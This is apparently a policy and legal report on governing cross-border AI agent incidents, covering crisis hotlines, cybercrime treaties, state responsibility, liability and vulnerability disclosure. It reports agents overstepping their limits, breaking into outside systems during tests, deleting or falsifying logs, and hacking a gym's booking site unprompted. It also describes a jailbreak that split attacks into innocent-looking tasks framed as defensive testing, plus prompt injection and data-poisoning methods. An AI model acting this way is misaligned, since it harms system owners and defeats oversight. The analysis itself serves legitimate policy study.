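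Chan's threshold would keep the number of messages low, but a government might then stay silent while its companies' agents moved through a foreign power network without causing an outage, which is when a warning would be most useful. Triolo's would cover a great deal of trivial activity. A reasonable compromise would be to warn the other country of any unauthorized entry into its critical infrastructure, government or military systems, whether or not it has done harm yet.

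It is also unclear who would staff the line. Triolo suggested technical specialists, perhaps at the institutes that already work on AI safety. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The two ideas are compatible if the specialists know whom to alert and have permission to do it.

The governments also have not said what they would have to tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An alert could be one sentence or the developer's full logs. Trump has suggested he would keep it short. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said in September, because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead. Kratsios, his technology adviser, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

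### Would a message prevent escalation?

Suppose an American laboratory is testing how well its agents find software flaws. Some of them get onto the internet and enter the network of a Chinese power operator, looking for material that would help with the test. They take an administrator's password, copy engineering files and delete some of the logs. The case for a crisis channel then depends on four premises:

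1. China cannot quickly tell whether the intrusion is an accident or an attack.
2. The US government learns of it in time to send a message before China responds.
3. Chinese officials believe the message.
4. Once they believe it, they have reason to hold back.

The premise that an accident would be hard to tell from an attack mostly holds. Hugging Face could not identify the developer from its own logs. The Chinese operator might trace the connection to a rented American server, but spies and criminals rent those too. The agents' behavior would offer some clues that it was an accident, since a saboteur has no use for the answers to a test. But analysts would need time to notice this, and the missing log entries would suggest an attack.

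The weakest premise is that an incident will be discovered in time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion. Hugging Face found its intruder before OpenAI did. Outsiders also reported intrusions at a German wiki and at RubyGems, a repository of software code, before OpenAI confirmed them, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

If the power operator found the agents on the third day and the laboratory found out on the 54th, China would have more than seven weeks to investigate and respond before the United States had any information to send. The channel might even make matters worse, because once the United States had promised to warn China about incidents involving American models, Chinese officials could take its silence as evidence that the incident was deliberate.

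Even a laboratory that discovered the intrusion promptly might not tell its government. No US federal law explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, according to *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, an opinion article by 李 and 赫德林 in a Singaporean newspaper. The voluntary accord that companies signed with the White House in September sets no deadline for telling a regulator. A government task force is designing a reporting system but can't enforce one. Triolo thinks both countries need domestic reporting rules before the channel can work, which seems right for any warning that has to come from the developer.

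The channel could still be useful if the victim's government could start the conversation. China would describe the intrusion and ask whether the agents were American, and the US government would ask the few companies with the most capable models to search their records. OpenAI identified its agents within days of Hugging Face's announcement, so a search can be fairly quick when a company knows what to look for. Bessent described only alerts that a government would send about its own country's models. Adding a right to ask, with a promise to answer within a day or two, would help more in this situation than a faster line.

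China would have to supply times and network addresses, which would reveal that its grid had a weakness and how well it could detect intruders. It might decide that the answer was not worth disclosing that. A search of laboratories' logs would also miss agents running on freely downloadable models, because no laboratory would have logs of them, so finding nothing would be weak assurance.

An American denial would not prove much by itself, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The denial would be more convincing if it came with the stolen password, a list of the machines the agents had reached and details of any hidden access they had left behind. The operator of those machines could use this information to shut the agents out, and a government planning sabotage would be reluctant to give up its access. A warning that arrived before China had noticed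 anything would also be more credible than an explanation afterward.

The laboratory's own record of the test would be the best evidence, but it could contain trade secrets. Chan suggested in EconoTimes that the two sides might begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that. The power operator might need only a list of compromised machines and passwords.

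In calm times, China would probably hold back even without a message, for reasons that include its trade truce with the United States and the risk of retaliation. A crisis channel would then mostly save some time and reduce anger. If a province had lost power during a military standoff, China's leaders would be under pressure to act and would find the message harder to believe. A channel is likely to matter most between these extremes, when officials suspect an attack but have not yet decided what to do. Proof that the laboratory had shut the agents down would help, since leaders find it easier to wait if the damage has stopped. China could accept that the incident was an accident and still demand compensation, which is a question of state responsibility.

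### The record of earlier channels

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recounts that Washington used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Moscow would not think they were joining the war. An American president might send a similar message about the power network. But Johnson knew where the aircraft were because his own navy had launched them, whereas a government may know nothing about a company's AI agents.

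The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with American and Soviet warships that harassed each other and sometimes collided. It banned actions such as simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, though they did not stop. One advantage was that both crews could see what had happened and which navy was involved. For AI agents, the annual review would be easier to copy than the rules, because developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will obey an order to keep their distance the way a captain can.

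The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The American and Russian centers operate day and night and mostly carry routine traffic. Under New START, an arms control treaty that expired in February 2026, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear forces. Staff who handle messages every week know that the line works and what a normal message looks like. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, treats the centers as a model for an AI channel, though one with limitations. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

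In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to cyber incidents and added a telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin. On October 31, 2016, President Barack Obama sent Russia a warning about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but a working line could not make up for the lack of trust between the two governments. Russia went on denying any involvement, and it is hard to tell whether the warning changed what it did.

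The American cyber channels with China were more fragile. A joint working group began in 2013, but China suspended it the next year after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed on a new dialogue about cybercrime, with a hotline for urgent cases. The dialogue's successor under the first Trump administration met once, in 2017, and then lapsed. China has also declined to talk during a crisis, refusing the Pentagon's request for a call between the defense ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

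War on the Rocks gives a similar warning based on European arrangements. Such measures are voluntary, so a government can easily abandon them, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a 2011 agreement. Negotiating them can also become an end in itself. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

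The two governments could name the people at each end of the line, send test messages every month, and practice with small incidents in which neither side has much to hide. None of this would require them to share technology or limit what their laboratories build. It would also help to keep technical staff on the line when ministers stop taking calls, but Beijing has often cut off contact in protest and might do the same with this line.

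## Legal responsibility for what an agent does abroad

If China accepted that an American agent had entered its power network by accident, it might still want someone to be punished or to pay compensation. The law separates criminal liability, which concerns whether a person or company committed a crime, from civil liability, which concerns who must compensate the victim. State responsibility is a third matter and concerns whether a government broke its obligations to another government, which can happen even if nobody committed a crime. Existing law settles most of these questions when a person told the agent to break in, but far fewer when nobody did.

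### What counts as illegal access

The main treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, whose members include the United States, Australia and Japan. Each member must make it a crime to access any part of a computer system intentionally and "without right". A prosecutor therefore has to show that the accused intentionally gained access and had no permission or other legal justification. Members may narrow the offence, for example by requiring that the intruder got past a security measure or wanted to obtain data.

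The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) treats running a public website as consent to visits, including visits by bots that retrieve information, so an agent that reads public pages commits no offence. The agent in the Medicare case ran commands on a server without an account, which goes well beyond reading public pages. The crime-mapping tool in New South Wales is a harder case, because it returned internal logs when a model requested them. The failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare may not be a crime everywhere, since the convention doesn't require countries to criminalize attempts at illegal access. The convention also leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law, which matters a great deal for agents.

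The European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) shows that the newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime defines illegal access in almost the same words as the Budapest Convention. The main difference is who has signed. China and Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention but have signed the UN one. A Russian official counted 95 signatories in October, according to *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. But signing doesn't bind a country to carry out the treaty, which takes effect only after 40 states have become parties, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office. In May 2026, the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, listed three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The United States was not among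 the signatories.

So neither convention would oblige the United States and China to help each other investigate an agent in a Chinese power network. They would have to rely on the bilateral legal assistance agreement they signed in 2000.

### Criminals, spies and developers

The simplest case is when a person directs an agent to commit a crime. Suppose an employee of the Brazilian travel agency gives its agent a stolen password and tells it to copy the Japanese hotel group's guest records. The agent is a tool, and the employee intended the access. The case would be a little harder if the employee had only said "find some guest records we can sell" and the agent had picked the hotel. Most courts would probably still find intent, because the employee wanted a break-in and didn't care where.

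The developer of the model would probably not be guilty of anything. Under the Budapest Convention, a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if they intend the crime to take place. The convention also bans hacking tools, but only those designed or adapted mainly for crime and supplied for that purpose. A general-purpose agent doesn't meet that description, and the ban expressly exempts authorized security testing.

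When a state backs the attackers, the crime is usually clear but the police can't reach the suspects. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) states with "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

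People chose the targets and built software that used Claude Code to carry out the attacks. To get around the model's safety training, they split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm. The agent then searched for valuable databases, wrote code to exploit flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. The agent also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

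The criminal case against the attackers is just as strong even though the agent did a large share of the work, because they chose the targets and wanted the agent to break in. The story they told the model also suggests that they knew they had no permission. But China doesn't extradite its citizens, and no court has tested Anthropic's finding. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities, which may be about as much as anyone can do in such a case.

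The law is hardest to apply when a developer's agent breaks into a system unprompted. The access is usually without right, but perhaps nobody intended it. The lawyer Blaine Hattie said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that agents are "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent isn't a legal person, so the prosecutor has to prove intention or knowledge by the person or company that deployed it. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, also expects this to be difficult to prove when a model acts of its own accord.

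In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff had only set a research task. In the Hugging Face case, they did want agents to exploit software flaws, but inside a test environment that the company was entitled to attack, which is different from wanting them to break into somebody else's system.

The treaty rules on company liability don't cover what an AI agent does when no person intended a crime. The Budapest Convention requires countries to hold a company liable if one of its leaders commits a listed crime for its benefit, or if a leader's poor supervision allows an employee to commit one. Either way, a person must have committed the crime. The UN convention requires liability for companies that take part in an offence, without mentioning their leaders, but somebody must still have acted intentionally.

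National law can go further. Australia's criminal code lets prosecutors prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. This might be the best route for people who want OpenAI in court, such as Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute. But the agent entered the Medicare site about a week before OpenAI's first known alarm. Walsh himself complains that OpenAI could have prevented the hacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet, which also suggests carelessness more than intent.

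Australian government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken the law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC. In November, the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, Information Age reported.

German prosecutors might see such a case differently, because in Germany a person who foresees a result as possible and accepts it can count as having intended it. They could argue that a developer that kept testing after several break-ins had accepted the next one. Two members of the Budapest Convention could therefore apply the same definition to the same facts and disagree about whether a crime occurred.

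### What a lower standard would change

Some crimes require only recklessness, meaning the accused knew of a substantial risk and took it without good reason. Others require only negligence, meaning the accused took far less care than a reasonable person would have, whether or not they noticed the risk.

A recklessness standard would matter most in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alarm, though a prosecutor would still have to show what the staff understood at the time. The standard would matter less in the Medicare case, which came before the alarm. Under a negligence standard, the court would consider whether an experimental agent should have had such free access to the internet, and why OpenAI took so long to notice what the agent had done.

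Like a reporting deadline that starts on discovery, a recklessness standard favors developers that don't monitor their agents. A negligence standard doesn't have this problem, but many people would object to sending an engineer to prison for an oversight. A reasonable compromise would be to apply that standard only to companies and punish them with fines.

The Australian government's review suggested something close to this. A company would commit an offence if it developed a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Britain and Australia already have similar offences for companies that fail to prevent bribery, but those require somebody to have paid or offered a bribe. The AI offence would not require a human wrongdoer, so it could cover an unprompted intrusion.

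The government has so far agreed only to consider this option. The suggested wording does not define harmful conduct, and it applies to whoever developed the model, even if another company gave the agent its passwords and tools. The developer of a freely downloadable model might be held responsible for what strangers do with it after removing its safeguards, unless the courts interpret "reasonable steps" leniently.

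Australia could pass such a law on its own, because the Budapest Convention sets only a minimum list of offences. Getting help from abroad would be harder. Many countries assist a foreign investigation only if the act would also be a crime under their own law, a condition called double criminality. If Australia alone made this kind of carelessness a crime, the United States might refuse to compel a company to produce evidence of it. Australian police would therefore benefit more from a modest offence adopted by both countries than from a strict one that existed only in Australia.

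The members of the Budapest Convention could begin with a guidance note. A Council of Europe collection includes notes they have already issued on how the convention applies to botnets, new forms of malware and spam. A note on agents could explain how courts might assess intent when a developer knows that its agents have broken into other systems before. It wouldn't bind any court, but governments could agree on it much faster than on a new offence.

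The UN convention is a less promising venue. In January 2026, negotiators failed to agree on rules of procedure for its members' meetings, mainly because they disagreed about the role of nongovernmental groups (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). A meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as another chance for Russia to advance its efforts to control information. Governments that share his concern are unlikely to want to reopen the text to address AI agents.

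### Getting an agent's logs from another country

If the Australian police did investigate, they would need OpenAI's records of the June test. The usual method is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to collect evidence. The police would go through Australia's Attorney-General's Department, which would send a request to the US Department of Justice. American officials would review the request and could then ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over the records.

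Because a formal request for data usually takes months, the Budapest Convention also lets a country ask for data to be preserved quickly. The company must then keep the specified records while the formal request goes ahead. A preservation order can last up to 90 days, and countries may allow renewals.

Governments have also created faster ways to get evidence from abroad. The Budapest Convention's second protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, lets investigators ask a service provider in another country directly for a customer's details. It also speeds up orders for traffic data, which shows where a message came from and where it went, but not what it contained. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and in its first two years only Serbia and Japan ratified it.

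The CLOUD Act, an American law from 2018, lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American companies. The first two agreements were with Britain and Australia. These orders can cover the content of messages, unlike the protocol's direct requests.

| Route | What investigators can get | Would it reach a US developer's own test logs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
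| Mutual legal assistance | Anything a court in the other country can order | Yes, but usually after months |
| Preservation request | Nothing at first; the company has to keep what it has stored | Yes, but only to stop the company from deleting them |
| Budapest Convention, second protocol | Customer details and traffic data; content mainly in emergencies | Probably not |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Customer data, including content, in cases of serious crime | No |

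The faster routes would help if a criminal in Sydney had used an American company's agent, because the police could get the suspect's account details and instructions. They help much less when the developer is under investigation. The protocol and the CLOUD Act agreements mainly concern data that a company holds for its users, and an internal test has no users. The CLOUD Act agreements also prohibit foreign police from targeting Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. Australia's agreement covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, but the maximum for Australia's basic offence of unauthorized access is two years. To get the Medicare logs, Australia would have to use the slow route or rely on OpenAI's cooperation.

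These methods all work only if the logs still exist. A preservation order applies only to data that a company has already stored, and neither cybercrime convention requires developers to keep records of what their agents do. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about 83 days after the intrusion. If the company had been deleting test logs after 60 days, Australia would have had no test logs to request. The victim's own records may not be enough, since Services Australia did not notice the intrusion and the agents at Hugging Face falsified logs.

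A duty to keep agents' logs would help investigators as well as developers searching for intrusions. The logs could record the commands agents run, the outside systems they contact and the credentials they use, and could be kept for perhaps a year where the agents can't alter them. They would be more useful if they also showed which agent had acted and for whom. The main objection is privacy, because people tell agents a great deal about themselves. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a law that required telecom companies to keep traffic data on practically everyone. But internal tests have no customers whose privacy could suffer, so governments could start by requiring logs of those. For agents that the public uses, it might be enough to log the agents' actions but not the conversations.

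Even a good rule on logs would miss agents that run on freely downloadable models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models make it harder to deter attackers by threatening to identify them. Investigators would have to rely on the company that rented out the server, or seize the computer.

### When a state is responsible

Attribution can mean a technical finding about who carried out an intrusion, or a legal conclusion that the intrusion counts as a state's own act. The legal rules come mainly from articles that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state is responsible for what its army, intelligence services and other organs do, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what private groups do on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for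 conduct it later adopts as its own.

A state may not be legally responsible for an operation just because it sponsored it. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for their abuses, because it had not controlled the operations in which they took place. If Chinese intelligence officers ran the campaign that Anthropic detected, it was China's own conduct. If a contractor ran it, holding China responsible would require showing that the state had given instructions or controlled the operation. In its announcement, Anthropic did not name a government agency or explain the evidence for its conclusion.

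These rules apply in much the same way when an AI agent is used. If an intelligence service's AI agent broke into a company that nobody had chosen as a target, the state would probably be responsible, just as it would be for an officer who exceeded orders. The state's responsibility is less certain if the agent is a contractor's.

The 2025 campaign was probably a crime in every country where it succeeded, but it may not have broken international law, even if a state carried it out. International law has no general ban on espionage, and governments disagree about whether such intrusions violate sovereignty. France holds that breaking into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain holds that there is no separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace.

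The Medicare intrusion was not an act of the US government, because OpenAI is a private company and nobody has suggested that officials ordered or controlled the test. Australia could hold the US responsible only for failing to prevent or stop the intrusion.

### Does a government have to supervise its developers?

Due diligence is a state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. The classic case began in 1946, when two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. In 1949, without deciding who had laid the mines, the International Court of Justice ruled that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

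Governments disagree about whether this duty applies to computer networks. In 2015, a group of experts from 20 countries wrote a similar rule into the UN's voluntary norms, saying that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful acts online. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, among others, regard due diligence as binding in cyberspace. Britain has argued that states' use of a nonbinding norm suggests that no binding rule has yet formed, and Israel and New Zealand have also expressed doubts. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, treats the duty as binding but does not interpret it as requiring states to monitor their networks or take general preventive measures.

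The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, argues in *AI Agents & Global Governance* that governments can manage many of the risks with existing international law. In Just Security, its staff described a duty of care that would cover malfunctions as well as misuse, and harm to private companies and individuals abroad as well as to other states. They acknowledge that an agent's actions are "not directly attributable to a state", and that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, while agents may act unpredictably.

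Governments with a narrower view of due diligence would dispute much of this. The duty in the Albanian case depended on knowledge, and malfunctions are usually unexpected. The court was also protecting the rights of states, so the duty would not obviously protect a foreign hotel group. The statement about attribution is too broad as well, since a state is responsible for an agent that its own intelligence service runs. Foreseeability, however, has been less of a problem since the summer of 2026, because no government that hosts a frontier developer can now plausibly claim it did not know that an agent might escape from a test.

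The United States probably doesn't have a binding duty to supervise its developers' tests. If Australia told Washington that a particular company's agents were inside Australian systems, there would be a much better argument that Washington had to take reasonable steps to stop them, at least if the intrusion was serious. The situation by late 2026 was between these two, with a government knowing that tests had repeatedly led to intrusions but not where the next one would happen. Under the narrower view, this general knowledge would probably not be enough to create a duty to act.

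Other areas of law impose stronger duties. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities would require a state to authorize such activities in advance, have the risk assessed and notify countries that might be harmed. However, the articles cover only physical consequences, and states have never turned them into a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further and makes states responsible for private companies' space activities, which require "authorization and continuing supervision". When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under a related liability treaty, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

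Rocket launches are easier to supervise than AI tests because they are few and easy to see, while an AI developer may run thousands of tests a day. A workable duty to supervise would cover only the most dangerous tests, such as tests of hacking ability with safeguards turned off. The host government would require developers to isolate these tests from the internet, and would order a test stopped if another country provided credible evidence of an intrusion. Governments could promise this in a declaration or an existing forum without waiting for a new AI treaty.

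Enforcement would still be weak. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance after its dispute with Nicaragua. The first three countries to ratify the UN cybercrime convention all opted out of its provision for taking disputes to the court.

### Suing for the damage

A victim can sue for compensation without a government's help and, at least in an ordinary negligence case, doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion. The hotel group could sue in Japan, where the damage occurred, or in the defendant's home country.

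Suing at home is more convenient for the victim, who may then have to collect the money abroad. Collecting is easier if the developer has assets in the victim's country. California generally recognizes foreign judgments for damages, though not fines, but no treaty obliges it to, because the United States has signed but not ratified a 2019 convention on recognizing judgments. The victim can instead sue a Californian developer in California, where courts can certainly hear the claim and each side has broad powers to obtain the other's documents. But a judge may dismiss a foreigner's case if another country's courts would be more suitable.

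A separate American law lets parties to a foreign lawsuit ask a US court for evidence from companies in the US. The hotel group might therefore be able to get the developer's logs for a case in Tokyo without going through either government, although the judge could refuse.

Victims of a state's AI agents are far less likely to be compensated, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. In 2017, an American appeals court dismissed a case against Ethiopia by a man in Maryland who said its government had infected his computer with spyware. The judges reasoned that part of the alleged wrong had taken place outside the United States.

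For private agents, it is often unclear whom to sue. The Medicare case is unusually simple, because OpenAI trained the model, set the task and ran the agent. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes a more typical case, in which an Australian named Andrew asked his agent to get him a place in a busy class. The agent found and exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system, although nobody had told it to break in. Andrew was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with Anthropic's Claude model.

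The gym could argue that Andrew was responsible for a tool he chose to use. He could reply that he had only asked for a gym class. OpenClaw's developers gave their software away, and open-source licenses usually disclaim liability. Anthropic supplied the model but didn't decide what the agent could access on Andrew's computer. A court might reduce any damages because the gym had left the flaw in its system. Contracts between the other parties could settle how they share the cost, but they don't limit the gym's claim because the gym hasn't signed them.

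The law firm Mallesons says that organizations in Australia will often be liable for what their agents do under negligence, contract, privacy or consumer protection law. So the company that deployed the agent is usually the first target for a claim, but it is unsettled how much of the cost it can pass back to the developer. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. The plaintiff still has to show that the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm.

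Newer laws help some victims but would have done little for Services Australia. The EU's revised rules on defective products, which apply from December 9, 2026, cover software and don't require proof of carelessness, but only individuals can claim under them. Australia's new right to sue for serious invasions of privacy covers only intentional or reckless ones, and Sparke Helmore warns that individuals may be unable to get evidence of what an AI company did. The agent in the Medicare case also doesn't appear to have taken any personal data.

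An agreement could draw on the treaties about nuclear accidents, the first of which dates from 1960. They direct all claims to the operator of the nuclear plant, even if a supplier was at fault. Operators must carry insurance, and the courts of one country, normally where the accident happened, hear all the claims. Similarly, an agreement on agents could let victims use their own country's courts to sue the company that ran the agent, and other members would promise to enforce the judgment. That company could then try to recover the money from the developer or the tool provider.

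This would help the hotel group, which could sue the travel agency without first working out which of four companies made the mistake. It would help the gym less, because Andrew ran the agent and probably has no insurance for this. When a consumer runs the agent, it would make more sense to direct claims to the agent's supplier, though free software may have no supplier that can pay.

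## Sharing vulnerabilities and defensive access across borders

Andrew's agent got into the gym's booking system through a flaw that somebody could have found and fixed beforehand. Security researchers find such flaws every day, and for ordinary software they have a well-established way of getting them fixed, even across borders. That process works less well for AI agents, and national laws now conflict over who must hear about a flaw and when. A newer problem is that a few American companies, along with the US government, decide which foreign defenders may use AI models that find flaws much faster than people can.

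### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, whoever reports a flaw to the software's maker keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the maker writes a patch. Many researchers allow 90 days and then publish whether or not a patch exists, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. If several companies ship the same code, a coordinator, often a national response team, tries to get them all to release patches on the same day.

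The flaw also gets a number, usually from the CVE program, which the American nonprofit MITRE runs with US government money. A hospital in Lyon and a bank in Osaka can use the number to check whether they have the same problem. That funding nearly lapsed in April 2025, which showed how much other countries relied on the program, and the EU opened its own database the next month. Finally, the maker publishes the patch and users install it, often slowly. Attackers take advantage of the delay by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see what the patch changed.

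### Why agent flaws fit badly

An ordinary flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code, and whoever maintains those lines can correct it. With prompt injection, no one involved can remove the flaw completely. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain paragraph, hidden in a calendar invitation, makes agents forward their users' email. The model's developer could train the model to ignore the paragraph. The maker of the harness could require a person's approval before any email goes out, and the company using the agent could revoke its permission to send email. Each can reduce the risk, but each can plausibly say that somebody else should. Even after a fix, an attacker may get around it by rewording the paragraph.

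A prompt injection that works on one agent may also work on agents from other developers, so the researcher who discovers it has to identify and warn every affected developer. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, notes that attackers can adapt some prompt injections to different models, though evidence on how often this works is still developing. It also says that AI flaws often don't fit existing disclosure procedures.

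Some flaws in agents can be patched like those in any other program, though. For example, a maintainer can fix a tool connector (the software that links an agent to an email account or a database) that fails to check passwords. Poisoned training data is much harder to fix. The OECD.AI article cites research by Anthropic and two British institutes, which found that as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behavior in models of very different sizes. Removing it may require retraining the model, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

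The severity of an agent flaw is also hard to rate. Makers of ordinary software rate flaws on a common scale from 0 to 10, but the AI industry has no equivalent for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would need changes to cover prompt injection, where the damage depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do.

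### Three sets of rules

| Place | What companies must report | Deadline | First recipient | Telling foreigners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Flaws in their products that a malicious actor has exploited | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The team passes reports to other affected EU countries |
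| China | Any flaw in their products, exploited or not | 2 days | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Before publication, only the product's provider may be told |
| United States | Nothing, for most companies | None | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, if they choose | No general ban |

The EU's reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since September 11, 2026, to any company that sells software or connected devices in the EU, wherever it is based. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organizations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing such products. This matters for agents because many connectors are open source.

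The Act was written with human attackers in mind, and OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case was arguably not a "malicious actor". A software maker might therefore not have to report a flaw that an agent exploited during a test, unless the episode also counted as a severe incident, which the Act covers separately.

China's rules date from 2021. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reproduces them in translation, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists the two-day deadline as current. A provider that learns of a flaw in a component must tell the component's maker immediately. People who discover a flaw may not publish it before a fix is available unless the authorities agree. They also may not share undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's provider.

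The ministry seems to take the reporting duty seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and told its American maintainers, as good practice requires. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

American law leaves most companies free to decide whether to share the vulnerabilities they find. CISA helps coordinate fixes and keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have exploited, which federal agencies must repair by set dates. When the government discovers a flaw, officials weigh the benefit of telling the maker against the flaw's value for spying. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, from the American security company Recorded Future, describes this process as generally favoring disclosure. An executive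 order of June 2, 2026, set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

### One connector under three laws

Imagine a connector that lets agents read a company's shared documents and send files to other people. A company in Seattle maintains it, gives the code away and sells a supported version in Europe through an office in Dublin. A company in Hangzhou has built the connector into an office assistant that it sells in China, and also in the EU through a representative in Germany.

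A flaw in the connector lets text in a document change the connector's settings, including the address where it sends backup copies. An attacker can collect the company's files by sharing a document with someone who works there. On Monday at 9 a.m., the Hangzhou company discovers that someone is exploiting the flaw against its customers.

| Deadline | What the Hangzhou company must do | Whose rule |
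| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | Tell the maintainer in Seattle | China |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Send an early warning to the German response team and ENISA | EU |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Send technical details to the Chinese ministry | China |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Tell the German team and ENISA the general nature of the flaw and of the attack | EU |

The EU and Chinese rules first conflict on Tuesday or Thursday. The German team and ENISA are foreign organizations, and neither is the connector's provider, so the report that the EU requires appears to be one that China forbids. The early warning may be harmless, since according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* it needs little more than a title and the names of the company and the product. But the 72-hour notice has to describe the flaw. The company's lawyers could argue that the Chinese ban applies to people who search for flaws, and not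 to a company reporting on its own product. The wording allows this reading, but a cautious company would ask Beijing first, and it would have less than three days to get an answer.

The Seattle company's own report would partly solve the problem. The company learned of the flaw on Monday and must itself report it to the Irish team and ENISA. No Chinese rule prevents this, so European authorities would get the technical facts even if the Hangzhou company didn't report. The Hangzhou company could still be in breach of EU law for not reporting, but the EU could fix this by accepting the maintainer's report on behalf of a company whose home country's law prevents it from filing one.

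The maintainer has a different problem. It wants an embargo until its patch is ready in, say, ten days, but officials in at least three countries will know about the flaw by Thursday. The US government may not know, since nobody has to tell it about a flaw in an American product. If nobody had exploited the flaw, the EU would require no report, and only the Chinese ministry would have a right to one.

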